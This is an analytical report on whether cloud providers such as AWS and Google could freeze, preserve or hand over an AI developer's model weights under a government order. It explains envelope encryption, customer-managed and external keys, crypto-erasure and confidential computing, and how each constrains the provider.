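# Customer-held encryption keys and confidential computing as limits on a cloud provider's power to seize AI model weights

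## What an order to a cloud provider could demand, and how stored weights are encrypted

Cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud rent out the computers on which many companies train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, and they store much of the resulting data. The most valuable part of that data is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with readable weights and suitable hardware and software can run the model. Customers have two main protections against their provider reading this data. They can keep control of the encryption keys, or they can use confidential computing, in which the hardware keeps data unreadable to the machine's operator even during processing.

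Vendors sell customer-held encryption keys and confidential computing mainly as defences against thieves and dishonest insiders. These protections also matter when a government orders a cloud provider to suspend an AI developer and wants the developer's weights frozen, kept safe or handed over to the state. The provider may be unable to comply, even if it is willing or legally required to.

The closest real cases so far have involved orders to developers. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, and Anthropic shut both off for all customers, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order* (2026). A month later a member of the U.S. House introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which would require a developer that receives an emergency order to preserve the model's weights.

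Existing law gives little guidance on what such orders should contain. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveys forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop anything, and none fully specifies what the parties must preserve or when operation may resume. Perez proposes an emergency power to order interruption at the infrastructure layer, which is where cloud providers operate. Such an order would need to specify what should be done with the weights, because the possible demands require quite different things of the provider.

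### The four acts

Words such as "seize" and "freeze" cover at least four separate acts. To distinguish them, it helps to know that ciphertext is encrypted data and plaintext is the same data in readable form.

| Act | What the provider does | What the provider must control |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Ends or refuses the computing that trains or runs the model | The machines |
| Lock | Keeps the developer from reaching, changing or deleting what it has stored | The developer's accounts and permissions |
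| Preserve | Keeps a copy that someone can still decrypt later | The ciphertext together with its key |
| Hand over | Gives the state a copy of the weights that it can read and run | The plaintext |

An order to stop a customer's work is the easiest to carry out, because a provider can cut power to a server or end the customer's rental without knowing anything about the work. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which assessed how providers could help enforce AI regulation, rated revoking service to a particular account "highly feasible" because providers already do it routinely. It considered withdrawing service from one particular model impossible at the time unless the provider looked at the customer's code or data. An order to stop a developer is therefore much simpler to carry out than an order to stop one of its models and leave the rest running.

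A state might want more than a stop mainly because a stop leaves the weights intact. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing) to train, but a cluster of only a few can run it afterwards. Ordinary training also leaves many copies of the weights on different chips and in saved files. A developer that loses its main provider could carry on elsewhere with any copy it can still reach. The state can't simply order the copies deleted, because Barnett considers the verifiable deletion of model weights an unsolved problem.

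To lock a developer's stored files, the provider suspends the developer's logins and blocks changes to the files, including any deletions the developer has already scheduled. The provider can do this without being able to read the files. A lock covers only what the provider holds, so if the key to the files is kept elsewhere, the developer can still destroy the key.

Preservation needs a stricter test than whether the files survive, because encrypted weights whose key no longer exists are as useless to an investigator as deleted ones. They are also useless to the developer if the suspension is mistaken or temporary. Suspensions do end. Perez records that Anthropic's models were back in service worldwide by 1 July 2026, less than three weeks after the order. A state that wants a suspension to be reversible has to make sure that a working key survives, although it need not hold that key or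 read anything itself.

Handing over the weights is the most demanding act an order could require, because the state must receive them unencrypted, along with enough of the surrounding software to run the model.

### What there is to take

Model weights are large files, but small enough to move quickly. A model with one trillion parameters (the numbers it learns) takes up 2 terabytes (TB) if each parameter occupies 2 bytes. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models, which anyone can download, at around 1 TB.

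During training the developer saves more than this. A checkpoint is a saved state of a training run, from which the run can resume after a failure. A common layout uses about 14 bytes for each parameter:

- 2 bytes for the working weight, the version the GPUs calculate with;
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the same weight, so that very small adjustments do not vanish in rounding;
- 8 bytes for two values kept by the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights, which record how that weight has been changing.

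For the trillion-parameter model this comes to 14 TB. Only the first 2 TB are needed to run the model, so a state that wants to test or use it can ignore the other 12 TB, which are needed to resume the training run exactly where it stopped. A developer with only the 2 TB could probably train the model further, but would first have to rebuild the optimizer's values.

Published figures for checkpoint size vary somewhat. *Optimizing Checkpoint Bandwidth for LLM Training* (Lockwood, 2025), an analysis for the storage company VAST Data, assumes 14 bytes per parameter, while Lockwood's earlier rule of thumb was 16. MLCommons, an industry body that publishes performance benchmarks, gives 15 TB for a trillion-parameter model and attributes 13.2 TB of that to the optimizer. Slides from OpenSFS (2026), a group that supports open-source file systems, list 18 TB for what appears to be the same benchmark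 model. The discrepancy may come from labelling, since StorageReview's *MLPerf Storage v3.0* describes the largest model in the newer version of the benchmark as having 1.25 trillion parameters. At that size, 18 TB is also a little over 14 bytes per parameter.

All of these versions can be copied in under half an hour over a network link that carries 100 gigabits a second. At that rate, which is 12.5 gigabytes a second, the 2 TB of weights alone take under three minutes, the 14 TB checkpoint takes about 19, and the 18 TB version takes 24. Copying can be much faster inside a data centre. *Aurora's DAOS and Lustre excel in MLPerf Storage Benchmark for large-scale AI* reports that a storage system at the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility wrote a complete checkpoint of a 405-billion-parameter model in under ten seconds. The time needed to copy the data is therefore unlikely to defeat an order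 to preserve it.

Deciding which data to copy is harder, because a training run produces many checkpoints. MLCommons modeled failure rates using the 419 failures that Meta reported over 54 days of training on 16,000 chips. It concluded that a cluster of that size should save a checkpoint about every nine minutes, or 155 times a day, and that a cluster of 100,000 chips should save one every minute and a half.

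Lockwood's data come from real storage systems, which recorded more than 85,000 checkpoints from 40 large training runs. In one run of an 800-billion-parameter model, a checkpoint reached shared storage only every 40 minutes. Lockwood infers that developers save often to drives inside each server and copy to shared storage less often, which would make the two findings compatible, but he could not observe the servers directly.

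If he is right, a provider that copies only the shared storage will miss the latest progress, and a provider that wipes the servers as it stops them will destroy it. Losing some minutes of a run that lasts weeks would matter little for preserving the model, but it could matter to an investigator who wants to know what the system was doing just before the stop.

### At rest, in transit and in use

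Whether any of these copies is readable depends on which of three states the data are in. Data at rest are in storage, like a checkpoint on a disk. Data in transit are moving across a network, for instance from the GPU servers to the storage system. Data in use are in the memory of a machine that is working on them.

Data are routinely encrypted at rest and in transit, but they are harder to protect in use because ordinary processors compute on plaintext. A model's weights are therefore readable in memory while it trains or answers questions, even if the developer has encrypted the files on disk. NVIDIA, which makes most of the GPUs used for AI, says in its 2023 post *Protecting Sensitive Data and AI Models with Confidential Computing* that confidential computing is meant to close this gap.

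On a rented server, the provider is best placed to read weights while they are in use, because it runs the host, meaning the physical server and the privileged software that divides it among customers. On an ordinary machine, that software can read any customer's memory. Even if a developer encrypts every file before storing it and keeps the key in its own office, it still exposes its weights to the provider each time it loads them into a normal rented GPU.

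### Envelope encryption

Cloud storage systems usually use envelope encryption, in which software encrypts the data with a data key and then encrypts the data key with a second key held in a key service. They rarely use one key directly on all of a customer's data. AWS describes this method in the documentation for its key service and calls the top-level key the root key. The method works as follows for one file of a checkpoint.

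1. The storage software asks the key service for a data key.
2. The key service generates the data key and encrypts a copy of it under the root key. As AWS's *Generate data keys* explains, the service can return both versions, one in plaintext for immediate use and one encrypted.
3. The software encrypts the file with the plaintext data key, and then erases that key from memory.
4. The software stores the encrypted data key next to the encrypted file.
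5. When someone wants to read the file, the software sends the encrypted data key back to the key service.
6. The key service checks that the caller has permission, decrypts the data key with the root key and returns it.
7. The software decrypts the file.

If *k* is the root key and *d* the data key, what ends up in storage is the pair

Encrypt(*k*, *d*), Encrypt(*d*, file).

The pair does not include the root key, and someone who copies both parts cannot decrypt them without it. AWS uses 256-bit root keys, so there are about 10<sup>77</sup> possible keys, far too many to try.

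A checkpoint consists of many files. In the MLCommons benchmark, 1,024 processes save the trillion-parameter model together, and each writes at least one file. Each file can have its own data key, and a single 32-byte root key can protect the entire 14 TB checkpoint by encrypting all the data keys.

This complicates an order to preserve data, because destroying the 32-byte key makes the 14 TB permanently unreadable even if the ciphertext is untouched. Engineers call this crypto-erasure, and companies use it legitimately to dispose of old data. It is much faster than deleting terabytes of files, and it also makes backups and copies held by others unreadable if they depend on the same key. These could include a copy of the ciphertext that the provider had just spent 19 minutes making.

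The developer can also change the root key without re-encrypting the files, because only the small data keys need encrypting again. If it then destroys the old root key, the provider's earlier copy still contains the same encrypted files, but the encrypted data keys stored with it can no longer be decrypted. The only encrypted data keys that still work are the new ones, which require the new root key.

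The same flexibility can help preservation, because software can encrypt one data key separately under several root keys, any of which will then open the file. With the encryption library that AWS offers for customers' own programs, the reader needs to decrypt only one of the encrypted data keys attached to a message. A second party could therefore hold a working key without anyone copying the data.

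The form of encryption that AWS uses also attaches a tag to the ciphertext, so anyone who decrypts the file can detect whether it was altered. This would matter if the weights were to serve as evidence. But checking the tag requires the key, so a provider that holds only ciphertext cannot use the tag to confirm that the weights it has preserved are intact and usable.

### Hardware that guards keys and memory

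The security of the arrangement depends on the root key, so key services keep root keys in hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices that store keys and use them internally without releasing them. AWS states that its root keys never leave its modules unencrypted, and that the modules have been validated at level 3 of the US federal standard for such devices. Nobody can therefore simply copy out a root key and hand it to the authorities. Anyone who wants to open a file must send its encrypted data key to the service for decryption. Who decides which requests the service accepts depends on how the customer has set up its keys.

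A hardware security module protects a key, but not 2 TB of weights in a GPU's memory. Confidential computing is meant to protect those weights by creating an enclave, a protected area inside a processor or around a whole virtual machine, and on some recent chips around a GPU. NVIDIA says the enclave shuts out the host's software, the cloud provider and anyone with physical access to the server. The claim about physical access is stronger than the others because it depends on how well the chips and their wiring resist physical tampering.

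The developer needs to verify that an enclave is real, because a dishonest host could run ordinary software that imitates one and wait for the developer to send the key. Attestation guards against this. The hardware produces a signed report identifying itself and the software it has loaded, and the developer or its key service checks the report before releasing any secret. NVIDIA's *What Is Confidential Computing?* describes the check as proof that the equipment is genuine and unmodified, obtained before any data is decrypted.

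Together, these parts let a developer leave its encrypted checkpoints on the provider's disks and have its key service release the data keys only to an enclave that passes the check. The enclave can then decrypt the weights on the provider's machine without the provider being able to read them.

### Whom an order can reach

A state that wants the weights can direct an order at three kinds of company, including the cloud provider and the developer. The provider has the machines, the accounts and the stored ciphertext, and can usually act within minutes without the developer's cooperation. The developer knows which files are the weights and which software they need, can normally decrypt them, and may have copies the provider doesn't know about. But the developer is the party under suspension, and an order addressed to it would give it time to destroy a key. Whether the law can force either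 company to decrypt the weights is a separate question from whether that company is able to.

The third party is the hardware manufacturer. It normally has neither the developer's files nor the developer's keys, so it can't hand over or decrypt a checkpoint stored on a disk. It matters for attestation, because the developer's trust in an enclave ultimately depends on the manufacturer's signature, and the manufacturer also writes much of the chip's low-level software. In principle, a state could pressure the manufacturer to sign for a weakened enclave, which the developer's checks would then accept as sound. That would be far more drastic than an order to a cloud provider, because it would give every other customer reason to doubt the same product.

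### What a provider can do by default

Many developers' data are protected by neither customer-held keys nor confidential computing. Suppose a developer stores its checkpoints with a provider, accepts the provider's default encryption, and trains on ordinary rented servers. The files are encrypted, but the provider runs the key service and ultimately decides which requests the service accepts. The provider also controls the host, including the memory that holds the weights while they are in use.

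In this situation the provider can technically carry out all four acts on whatever it stores. It can end the training run and suspend the developer's accounts. It can copy the 14 TB and keep the root key in service so that the copy stays readable. It can hand over the weights by using its own key service to decrypt the 2 TB and writing them to a disk for the state. If the developer had encrypted the files itself, the provider could still take the weights from memory the next time they were in use, as long as it did so before the stop.

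The closest published support for this is Heim and colleagues' description of the controls that providers already have, which include granting and revoking access to hardware and storing and maintaining customers' data. They were writing about regulation and wanted providers to help while respecting customers' confidentiality, so they did not examine a seizure of weights. They conclude that some tasks are impossible without looking at a customer's code or data, but on an unprotected system the main obstacles to looking are contracts, privacy law and the provider's internal rules on staff access. These obstacles are serious, and large providers build their systems so that no single employee can get round them, but a company that has decided to obey an order can change its own rules.

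Even here the provider's power has practical limits. The developer doesn't have to label its files, so a provider looking through thousands of checkpoints might need help to tell the finished model from failed experiments. It would also need the developer's code to run what it found. It can't reach copies on the developer's own machines or with a rival provider, and 2 TB moves quickly enough that a developer expecting an order has plenty of time to make such a copy.

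## Keys kept in the cloud provider's own key service

A developer that wants more control than default encryption offers can use a customer-managed key. The root key stays in the provider's key service, but the developer decides who may use it, can disable it or schedule its deletion, and can see a log of its use. AWS offers this through its Key Management Service (KMS), Microsoft through Azure Key Vault and Google through Cloud KMS. *Key players* (Rogers, 2025), an analysis for the data-centre advisory body Uptime Institute, groups the three together because each provider keeps the keys in its own data centres.

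Developers have to opt in to this protection. AWS has automatically encrypted every new file in S3, its main storage service, since January 2023, but by default it uses keys that S3 manages. Microsoft advises Azure customers with strict data sovereignty requirements to plan their own key management. Azure's and Google's key services differ from AWS's in details such as waiting periods and support procedures.

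### One read of a stored checkpoint

Suppose a training program on a server rented from AWS needs to reload one file of a checkpoint from S3. The file has its own data key, which S3 stores beside it in encrypted form. The read takes six steps.

| Step | What authorizes it | Machine that performs it | What is in plaintext there |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program asks S3 for the file | The developer's account credentials, which sign the request | The rented server | Nothing yet |
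| S3 sends the encrypted data key to the key service | The developer's request | An S3 server | Nothing yet |
| The key service checks for permission to decrypt | The key policy, a list of permissions that the developer's account controls | An AWS front-end host | Nothing yet |
| A hardware security module uses the root key to decrypt the data key | The front-end host's credentials | An AWS module | The root key, for a few milliseconds, and the data key |
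| The module returns the data key over an encrypted session | The same credentials | The front-end host, then S3 | The data key |
| S3 decrypts the file and sends it over an encrypted connection | The developer's original request | S3, then the rented server | The data key in S3, and the file on both machines |

AWS runs every machine in the table. The developer supplies a signed request and a policy, and the module checks neither. According to AWS's *FIPS 140-3 Non-Proprietary Security Policy* (2024), written for the module's government certification, the module accepts commands from front-end hosts acting for customers, from other internal hosts, and from authorized AWS employees. Customers cannot reach it directly.

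Kevin Lee, a product manager at AWS, likewise said in a conference talk that the module has no concept of tenancy, meaning it has no built-in separation between customers' keys (*AWS re:Invent 2025*, a machine-made transcript published by Kazuya). Software on AWS's front-end hosts, outside the tamper-resistant hardware, therefore enforces the developer's permissions.

A cost-saving option removes some of these checks. AWS's *Reducing the cost of SSE-KMS with Amazon S3 Bucket Keys* describes bucket keys, with which S3 obtains an intermediate key from the key service and keeps it for a limited time. This can cut the cost of key requests by up to 99 percent, an attractive saving for a checkpoint of a thousand files. Later requests that use the intermediate key skip the key service and its check against the key policy, so if a developer withdraws a permission, the change may not take full effect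 at once.

### The evidence that nobody can extract a key

AWS states that there is "no mechanism for anyone, including AWS service operators" to view or export a plaintext key, even during disaster recovery. The design partly supports this claim. The module holds plaintext keys only in volatile memory, which it erases when it shuts down. AWS's *Internal communication security* adds that several operators must sign any command that would change the module's critical protections. In the talk that Kazuya transcribed, Lee said that operators have no access to a working module and can load new software only after it has restarted with its memory blank, and only with a code review and the approval of several people.

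Some of the evidence comes from outside AWS. *Certificate #4884* (2024), issued by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), confirms the module's level 3 rating and records that it erases its keys as soon as it detects physical tampering. The certificate applies only to one hardware version with one firmware version. It is labelled "interim validation" and has a sunset date of 17 November 2026. AWS has since moved to newer firmware, which sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT entry* (2026) listed as under test in May and June 2026. Lee cited an audited rule that AWS's firmware must always be either validated or undergoing validation, so a new version can apparently go into service before it is certified.

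AWS also lists outside audits of the key service, including Service Organization Controls (SOC) reports, ISO certifications and assessments under the US government's FedRAMP programme. In a statement in Global Security Mag's *Delivering on the AWS Digital Sovereignty Pledge*, AWS reports that the security consultancy NCC Group reviewed the architecture of Nitro, the system beneath its rented servers, and found no design gap that would undermine AWS's claims about operator access. That finding matters for weights in use, but the review did not cover the key service.

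This is good evidence that a lone employee could not copy a root key, but much weaker evidence about what AWS could do if its management, engineers and operators all acted on an order. The certificate covers only what is inside the module's case, and the hosts that check customers' permissions are outside it.

### Using a key without extracting it

Reading the weights requires only that the key service accept a decryption request for each data key. A checkpoint of 1,024 files with one data key each would take 1,024 requests, and Lee put the service's normal traffic at more than 30 billion requests an hour. AWS says it uses customers' keys only for "authorized requests" from the customer or the customer's delegate, so under an order, the protection depends on who can make a request count as authorized.

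The key policy is the most visible control. Under AWS's *Default key policy*, the account that owns a key has full access to it, and the account's administrators can grant permissions to others. AWS describes the owner's control over these permissions as "complete and exclusive".

Yet AWS can restore access to a key that nobody in the account can manage any longer, and it tells customers in that position to contact support. *KMS Key Policy Privilege Escalation* (Wittig, 2024) describes AWS resetting a key's policy after checking that no administrator could reach the key and confirming the request by telephone. An answer in the AWS forum thread *Unable to delete the KMS Customer managed keys* also describes an internal team that verifies the loss of access before restoring it. Wittig, who has written a book on AWS, argues that the company should not be able to reset key policies at all.

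AWS therefore has a working procedure for replacing a key's policy without approval from anyone named in the old policy. The published accounts describe it only as a service to customers who have asked for help, and do not indicate that AWS has used it for a government. But the safeguards they describe are checks by staff, which AWS could presumably change if it decided to obey an order. Changing them would not let AWS use a key whose material it lacked.

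AWS also controls the software, and we can infer that it could run a version of the front end that skipped the policy check for one customer's key. The module would receive a command from an accepted host and would have no customer policy of its own to check it against. Lee said that only "attested" front-end systems can send requests to the modules, which suggests that AWS verifies those hosts too, but AWS presumably decides what passes.

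Changing S3 might be simpler, because S3 has both the data key and the readable file whenever the developer reads a checkpoint. Altered storage software could keep a copy during the developer's next read. Like taking weights from memory, this would work only before the stop.

AWS can also refuse the developer's requests by suspending the developer's account, because it runs the system that verifies account credentials. Suspension alone does not give AWS staff permission to decrypt anything. AWS might be able to create a new identity inside the account and grant it that permission, but this too is an inference from who operates the system. The developer's log would normally show decryption requests to the key service, although a suspended developer might be unable to see it.

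Rogers reaches a similar conclusion on legal grounds. The US Cloud Act covers data in a provider's "possession, custody, or control", and Rogers considers this to include keys in the provider's key service, even those the customer manages. For default encryption, he adds that US authorities could make the provider decrypt the data with the key. He does not explain how a provider would surrender a customer-managed key that its modules will not export, so his argument fits AWS's design best if authorities make the provider use the key rather than hand it over. He notes that his analysis is not legal advice. Microsoft's surrender of recovery keys for BitLocker, its disk-encryption product, was technically simpler because Microsoft had copies.

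### Imported keys and dedicated modules

Some customers generate the root key in their own equipment and import it into the provider's service. According to Lee, many already had teams that managed keys across the organization, and others felt safer keeping their own copy. The customer encrypts the root key so that only an AWS module can decrypt it, then sends it to AWS. The module decrypts it and re-encrypts it under its own key. NIST's certificate gives no assurance about the strength of imported keys.

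After the import, a read goes through the same six steps on the same AWS machines. If AWS could cause an authorized request for a key it had generated, it could do so for an imported one, even though the developer has its own copy of the key.

Importing a key does make it easier for the developer to take it away from AWS. The developer can delete the imported key material and restore it later by importing it again, whereas deleting the key's whole entry in the service is permanent. AWS's instructions describe a waiting period for deleting the entry but mention none for deleting the material. A developer could therefore leave AWS with terabytes of ciphertext that it could not decrypt without the developer's copy of the key.

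AWS ties each ciphertext to the key entry that produced it, so a new entry with identical key material cannot decrypt the old files. A state that seized the developer's copy of the key material could therefore decrypt those files only if AWS had kept the original entry.

Customers can also rent a dedicated hardware security module inside AWS's data centres through a service called CloudHSM. They control the module, and KMS passes requests on to it. Rogers regards this as a real improvement, since the provider supplies the appliance but cannot get at the keys inside. The developer also has more power to refuse, because it can disconnect the module from KMS. While the module is connected, however, it still processes requests from KMS, and S3 still decrypts the file on its own server. AWS does not remove deleted keys from backups of these modules, so a developer that thinks it has destroyed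 a key may have left a working copy behind.

### Stopping the work and locking the files

A customer-managed key does not affect the provider's ability to stop a model, since the provider can end a server rental without using the key. Disabling the key may not stop the work either, because a running program already has the weights in memory, and AWS warns that making a key unusable may not immediately affect the data keys it protects. A training run could continue until it next needed the key service.

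A lock has to cover the key as well as the files, because encrypted files can't be read once their key is deleted. By default, AWS's console gives a key's administrators permission to schedule and cancel its deletion. After someone schedules a deletion, AWS waits 7 to 30 days (30 by default), though the actual wait can be up to 24 hours longer. Nobody can use the key during this time, but anyone with the right permission can still cancel the deletion. When the wait ends, AWS permanently deletes the key.

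Suspending the account after a deletion has been scheduled could make this worse. If the developer schedules a seven-day key deletion on Monday and AWS suspends the account on Tuesday, the developer can do no further damage, but the people who could have cancelled the deletion may also have lost access. AWS's instructions don't cover whether suspension pauses the countdown. AWS could presumably restore a permission through its support procedure and cancel the deletion itself, though it does not document doing so under an order. A careful order would require the provider to find and cancel pending deletions before removing anyone's access.

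Closing the account is riskier than suspending it. AWS states that a closed account's keys become inaccessible. It also states that it never deletes a key unless the customer has scheduled the deletion, which implies that the keys continue to exist for some time. Neither statement covers how long AWS could restore the keys or what happens to the stored files. An order meant to preserve the weights would therefore need to set its own retention period and forbid closure until that period had passed.

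### Preserving a readable copy

Preservation may be easier here than when the developer holds the key, because the same company has both the ciphertext and the key. The provider can copy the files within minutes and leave the key where it is. AWS keeps encrypted copies of its customers' root keys in storage designed to be extremely durable, and it can check a key's recorded status to see whether the key is enabled or awaiting deletion.

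Retention locks and snapshots, the usual tools for protecting stored files, do not protect the root key needed to read those files. A retention lock prevents anyone from deleting a file for a set period, and a snapshot is a copy of the data as it stood at one moment. A copy may use a different root key from the original, because S3 requires the key to be in the same geographic region as the files it protects. The provider therefore has to find out which key each copy uses and secure that key too. If the developer destroys that key, the copy becomes unreadable even if a lock prevents anyone from deleting it.

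The waiting period gives the provider time to prevent this. If AWS generated the key and keeps it in its own modules, permanent deletion takes at least seven days, so the provider can secure the key even if the developer requested deletion before the order arrived. A developer that imported its key can avoid the delay by deleting the imported key material, so the provider would have to block the developer's permissions before it does so.

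AWS does not keep a list of the files that each key protects. According to Lee, each ciphertext carries an identifier for its key, so the provider can use the files to identify the relevant keys. Freezing every key in the account is probably safer, since overlooking one could make a whole group of files unreadable.

A developer may also have copies of one key in several AWS regions. To delete the primary copy, the developer must first delete all the others, and the primary's waiting period starts only once they are gone. The developer can recreate a deleted copy from the primary. Such a key is harder to destroy quickly, but an order limited to one region might miss some of the files the key protects.

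### Handing over the weights

The documented way to give a state readable weights requires the developer to grant access. A key policy can let users from another AWS account use the key, so the developer could let a government account decrypt the files without the root key leaving AWS's modules. The government would also need permission to fetch the files. This works only with a customer-managed key, because AWS does not let customers share files between accounts if the files are encrypted with keys AWS manages for them. The developer could also use this method to preserve the weights, by giving permission to an independent custodian instead of the state.

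If the developer refuses, AWS has no published procedure for reading the files on a government's behalf. It would have to reset the key policy, alter its own software or create a new identity in the developer's account. These routes are inferences from AWS's control of the service, and testing them might reveal obstacles that its public documents do not describe. Still, the machines already decrypt these files whenever the developer asks, and AWS controls the software that determines whose requests they accept. A handover therefore looks technically possible as long as the root key exists.

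If the developer had encrypted the checkpoint with its own software and key before uploading it to S3, AWS could remove the encryption that S3 had added, but the checkpoint would still be encrypted with the developer's key.

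## Keys kept outside the cloud: AWS External Key Store and Google External Key Manager

A developer that encrypts its checkpoints before uploading them has to manage all the encryption itself. AWS External Key Store and Google Cloud External Key Manager are more convenient. The developer keeps the root key in equipment outside the provider's data centres, and the provider's services contact that equipment when they need to decrypt a data key. The provider has the ciphertext but lacks a key needed to read it, so an order addressed only to the provider may fail if the developer refuses to help.

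### A decryption request that leaves AWS

The developer supplies and runs an external key manager and a proxy. The key manager is usually a hardware security module, although AWS also accepts software. The proxy is a program that receives requests from KMS and translates them for the developer's brand of key manager. KMS never contacts the key manager directly, and AWS's *External key stores* states that KMS cannot create, view, manage or delete the keys inside it.

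Each data key gets two layers of encryption. When S3 stores a new file, KMS generates a data key *d* and encrypts it under a root key *a* that stays in AWS's modules. KMS sends the result to the developer's proxy, and the key manager encrypts it again under the external key *e*. S3 then stores this next to the encrypted file:

Encrypt(*e*, Encrypt(*a*, *d*)).

Reading the file removes the layers in reverse order.

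1. The training program sends S3 a request for the file, signed with the developer's account credentials.
2. S3 sends the doubly encrypted data key to KMS.
3. KMS checks the key policy, as it would for any customer-managed key, and forwards the data key to the developer's proxy. It signs this request with a credential that the developer has given it.
4. The proxy checks the signature and applies any further rules the developer has set.
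5. The key manager removes the outer layer with *e*, and the proxy returns the result to KMS.
6. An AWS module removes the inner layer with *a*, and KMS gives S3 the plaintext data key.
7. S3 decrypts the file and sends it to the program.

Steps 4 and 5 let the developer refuse, which it cannot do when AWS holds the whole key. The last two steps are unchanged, so altered storage software could still keep a copy during the developer's next read.

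The proxy also depends on AWS for the details of each request, such as which user in the developer's account made the call and which key it concerns. The developer can set the proxy to refuse all but certain users, but the signature proves only that the request came from KMS. If the proxy stayed connected during an order, AWS could in principle send it requests that looked like the developer's own. AWS does not describe doing this, and the developer would still have its own log of the requests.

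The developer gets the most independence by keeping both the proxy and the key manager on its own premises. AWS also lets customers run the proxy on machines rented from AWS and put the key manager in any other company's cloud. If the proxy runs on an AWS server, an order to stop all the developer's machines would shut it down and cut off the external key. AWS would also control the machine that holds the proxy's credentials for the key manager. If the key manager is in another cloud, the state could send a second order to that provider.

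Double encryption also restricts the developer, which cannot decrypt the data keys outside AWS even with the external key. AWS can therefore lock the developer out of its own files by refusing to use the AWS key, *a*, and nobody can recreate *a* once it has been deleted. A state that seized the developer's key manager would still need AWS's cooperation to read the checkpoint, and an order to preserve the weights would have to protect both keys.

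### What keeps working after the developer withdraws the key

The developer can withdraw the external key by switching off the proxy, disconnecting it from the key manager, or deleting the key. AWS describes the proxy as "a kill switch you control". AWS can't impose its usual waiting period of at least seven days before the key is deleted, because the deletion happens in equipment that AWS does not run. Suspending the developer's AWS account would not prevent the deletion.

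Withdrawing the external key blocks new requests to decrypt data keys, but does not remove data keys that AWS services already have. If the developer uses bucket keys, the cost-saving option described earlier, S3 keeps keys in memory for a few minutes and may still be able to decrypt some files during that time.

A disk attached to a running server can keep working for much longer. When the developer attaches the disk, AWS decrypts the disk's data key and places that key in the Nitro hardware, which encrypts everything the server writes to the disk and decrypts everything it reads. According to AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys*, withdrawing the root key has no immediate effect on the server or the disk, because the hardware no longer needs it. AWS removes the data key only when someone detaches the disk, and the next attempt to attach the disk then fails. AWS gives no time limit,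 so a training run that needed only its attached disks could presumably continue for days or weeks.

Google's servers behave similarly by default, but Google Cloud's *Protect resources with Cloud KMS keys* describes an option that shuts a server down within seven hours after the developer revokes the key to one of its disks. After revocation, nobody can start a server with that disk, attach the disk to another server or take a snapshot of it. If the developer has only disabled the key, it can reverse all this by enabling the key again.

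Customers can't use their own keys to encrypt Google's Local SSDs, the fast drives inside its servers. Google manages the keys for these drives and deletes them when the rental ends. If Lockwood is right that developers save most checkpoints to drives inside each server first, an external key may not protect the newest checkpoints on Google's machines. Those checkpoints would also become unreadable as soon as Google ended the rental.

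With external keys, stopping a model can conflict with preserving it. Once the developer has withdrawn the key, the provider may have readable weights only on the running servers. Shutting those servers down clears their memory and removes the data keys for their disks. A provider told to stop the model and preserve it would have to copy the weights from memory first, which confidential computing is meant to prevent.

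### A 14 TB copy that nobody can open

Suppose a developer has stored the 14 TB checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model in S3 as 1,024 files, each with its own data key. The developer keeps the external key in its own building and does not use bucket keys. AWS then receives an order to freeze and preserve the checkpoint.

| Time | Event | Who could decrypt AWS's ciphertext |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | AWS suspends the developer's accounts and blocks deletion of the files | AWS and the developer together |
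| 9:01 | AWS starts copying the files and their encrypted data keys at 100 gigabits a second | AWS and the developer together |
| 9:10 | The developer notices that its logins have failed, and destroys the external key and every backup of it | Nobody |
| 9:20 | AWS finishes the copy | Nobody |

AWS has locked both complete sets of files, and the developer can't reach or change them. But the files are unusable, because every data key is still inside a layer of encryption that only the destroyed 32-byte key could remove. AWS's own root key is intact but can't remove that layer. AWS describes ciphertext in this state as "effectively crypto-shredded", another term for crypto-erased.

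If the developer had only switched off the proxy at 9:10, the copy would be just as unreadable that morning, but someone could still decrypt it later. It would count as preserved only if the developer kept the external key safe. AWS could not confirm this independently, because the developer runs the proxy that can report whether the key is enabled. A successful test decryption would be better evidence, though it would only show that the key worked at that moment.

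Destroying the key also leaves the developer unable to use either AWS copy. That loss might be small if the developer has the weights elsewhere, but enormous if it doesn't. Destroying the key might also be illegal if the developer has a duty to preserve the weights.

AWS's best chance to preserve a readable copy would have been before 9:10, while the proxy was still responding. In that time it would have needed to request decryption of only the 1,024 data keys, which total about 33 kilobytes at 32 bytes each, and not all 14 TB of data. If AWS had kept the decrypted keys, the developer could no longer have made the checkpoint unreadable by destroying the external key. The requests might not have looked unusual, because a training job that reloads a checkpoint after a failure also needs all 1,024 files.

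AWS's control of its own software suggests that it could collect plaintext data keys, but it publishes no procedure for doing so. AWS says that its services destroy these keys after encrypting a file, apart from those they cache. A developer could make collection harder by limiting how many requests its proxy accepts, or by requiring a person to approve large batches. If a provider did collect the data keys, changing the root key afterwards would not help, because the data keys would stay the same. The developer would have to re-encrypt the files with new data keys, and any copy of the files the provider had already made would stay readable.

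An order that begins by suspending the developer's accounts is therefore risky if the state wants the weights preserved, because it alerts the developer while the developer still controls the external key. Securing the data keys first would avoid this, but the provider would have to act secretly against its own customer, using a capability it may not have built.

### Google's reason codes

Google's system works in much the same way. A Google service sends a request to Google's key service, which contacts the developer's key manager. Google Cloud also encrypts data keys twice, so decryption requires both Google's internal key and the external one. Google says it never stores or caches the external key.

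Google adds an optional feature, Key Access Justifications, that attaches a reason code to each request. Key managers from Fortanix and Thales can automatically approve or refuse requests based on the code. Google Cloud's *Justification reason codes* lists several codes that could matter under an order.

| Code | What it covers | Relevance to an order |
|---|---|---|
| THIRD_PARTY_DATA_REQUEST | Access by Google in response to a legal request or legal process | The developer can refuse these requests |
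| GOOGLE_INITIATED_REVIEW | Access by Google for security, fraud, abuse or compliance purposes | It might cover an inspection of a suspended customer |
| MODIFIED_CUSTOMER_INITIATED_ACCESS | Access from the customer's account within seven days of certain interventions by Google, such as resetting the organization's root account | It could warn the developer that someone else has taken over its account |
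| CUSTOMER_AUTHORIZED_WORKFLOW_SERVICING | Several kinds of access, when a technical fault prevents a more precise code | Google recommends allowing it |
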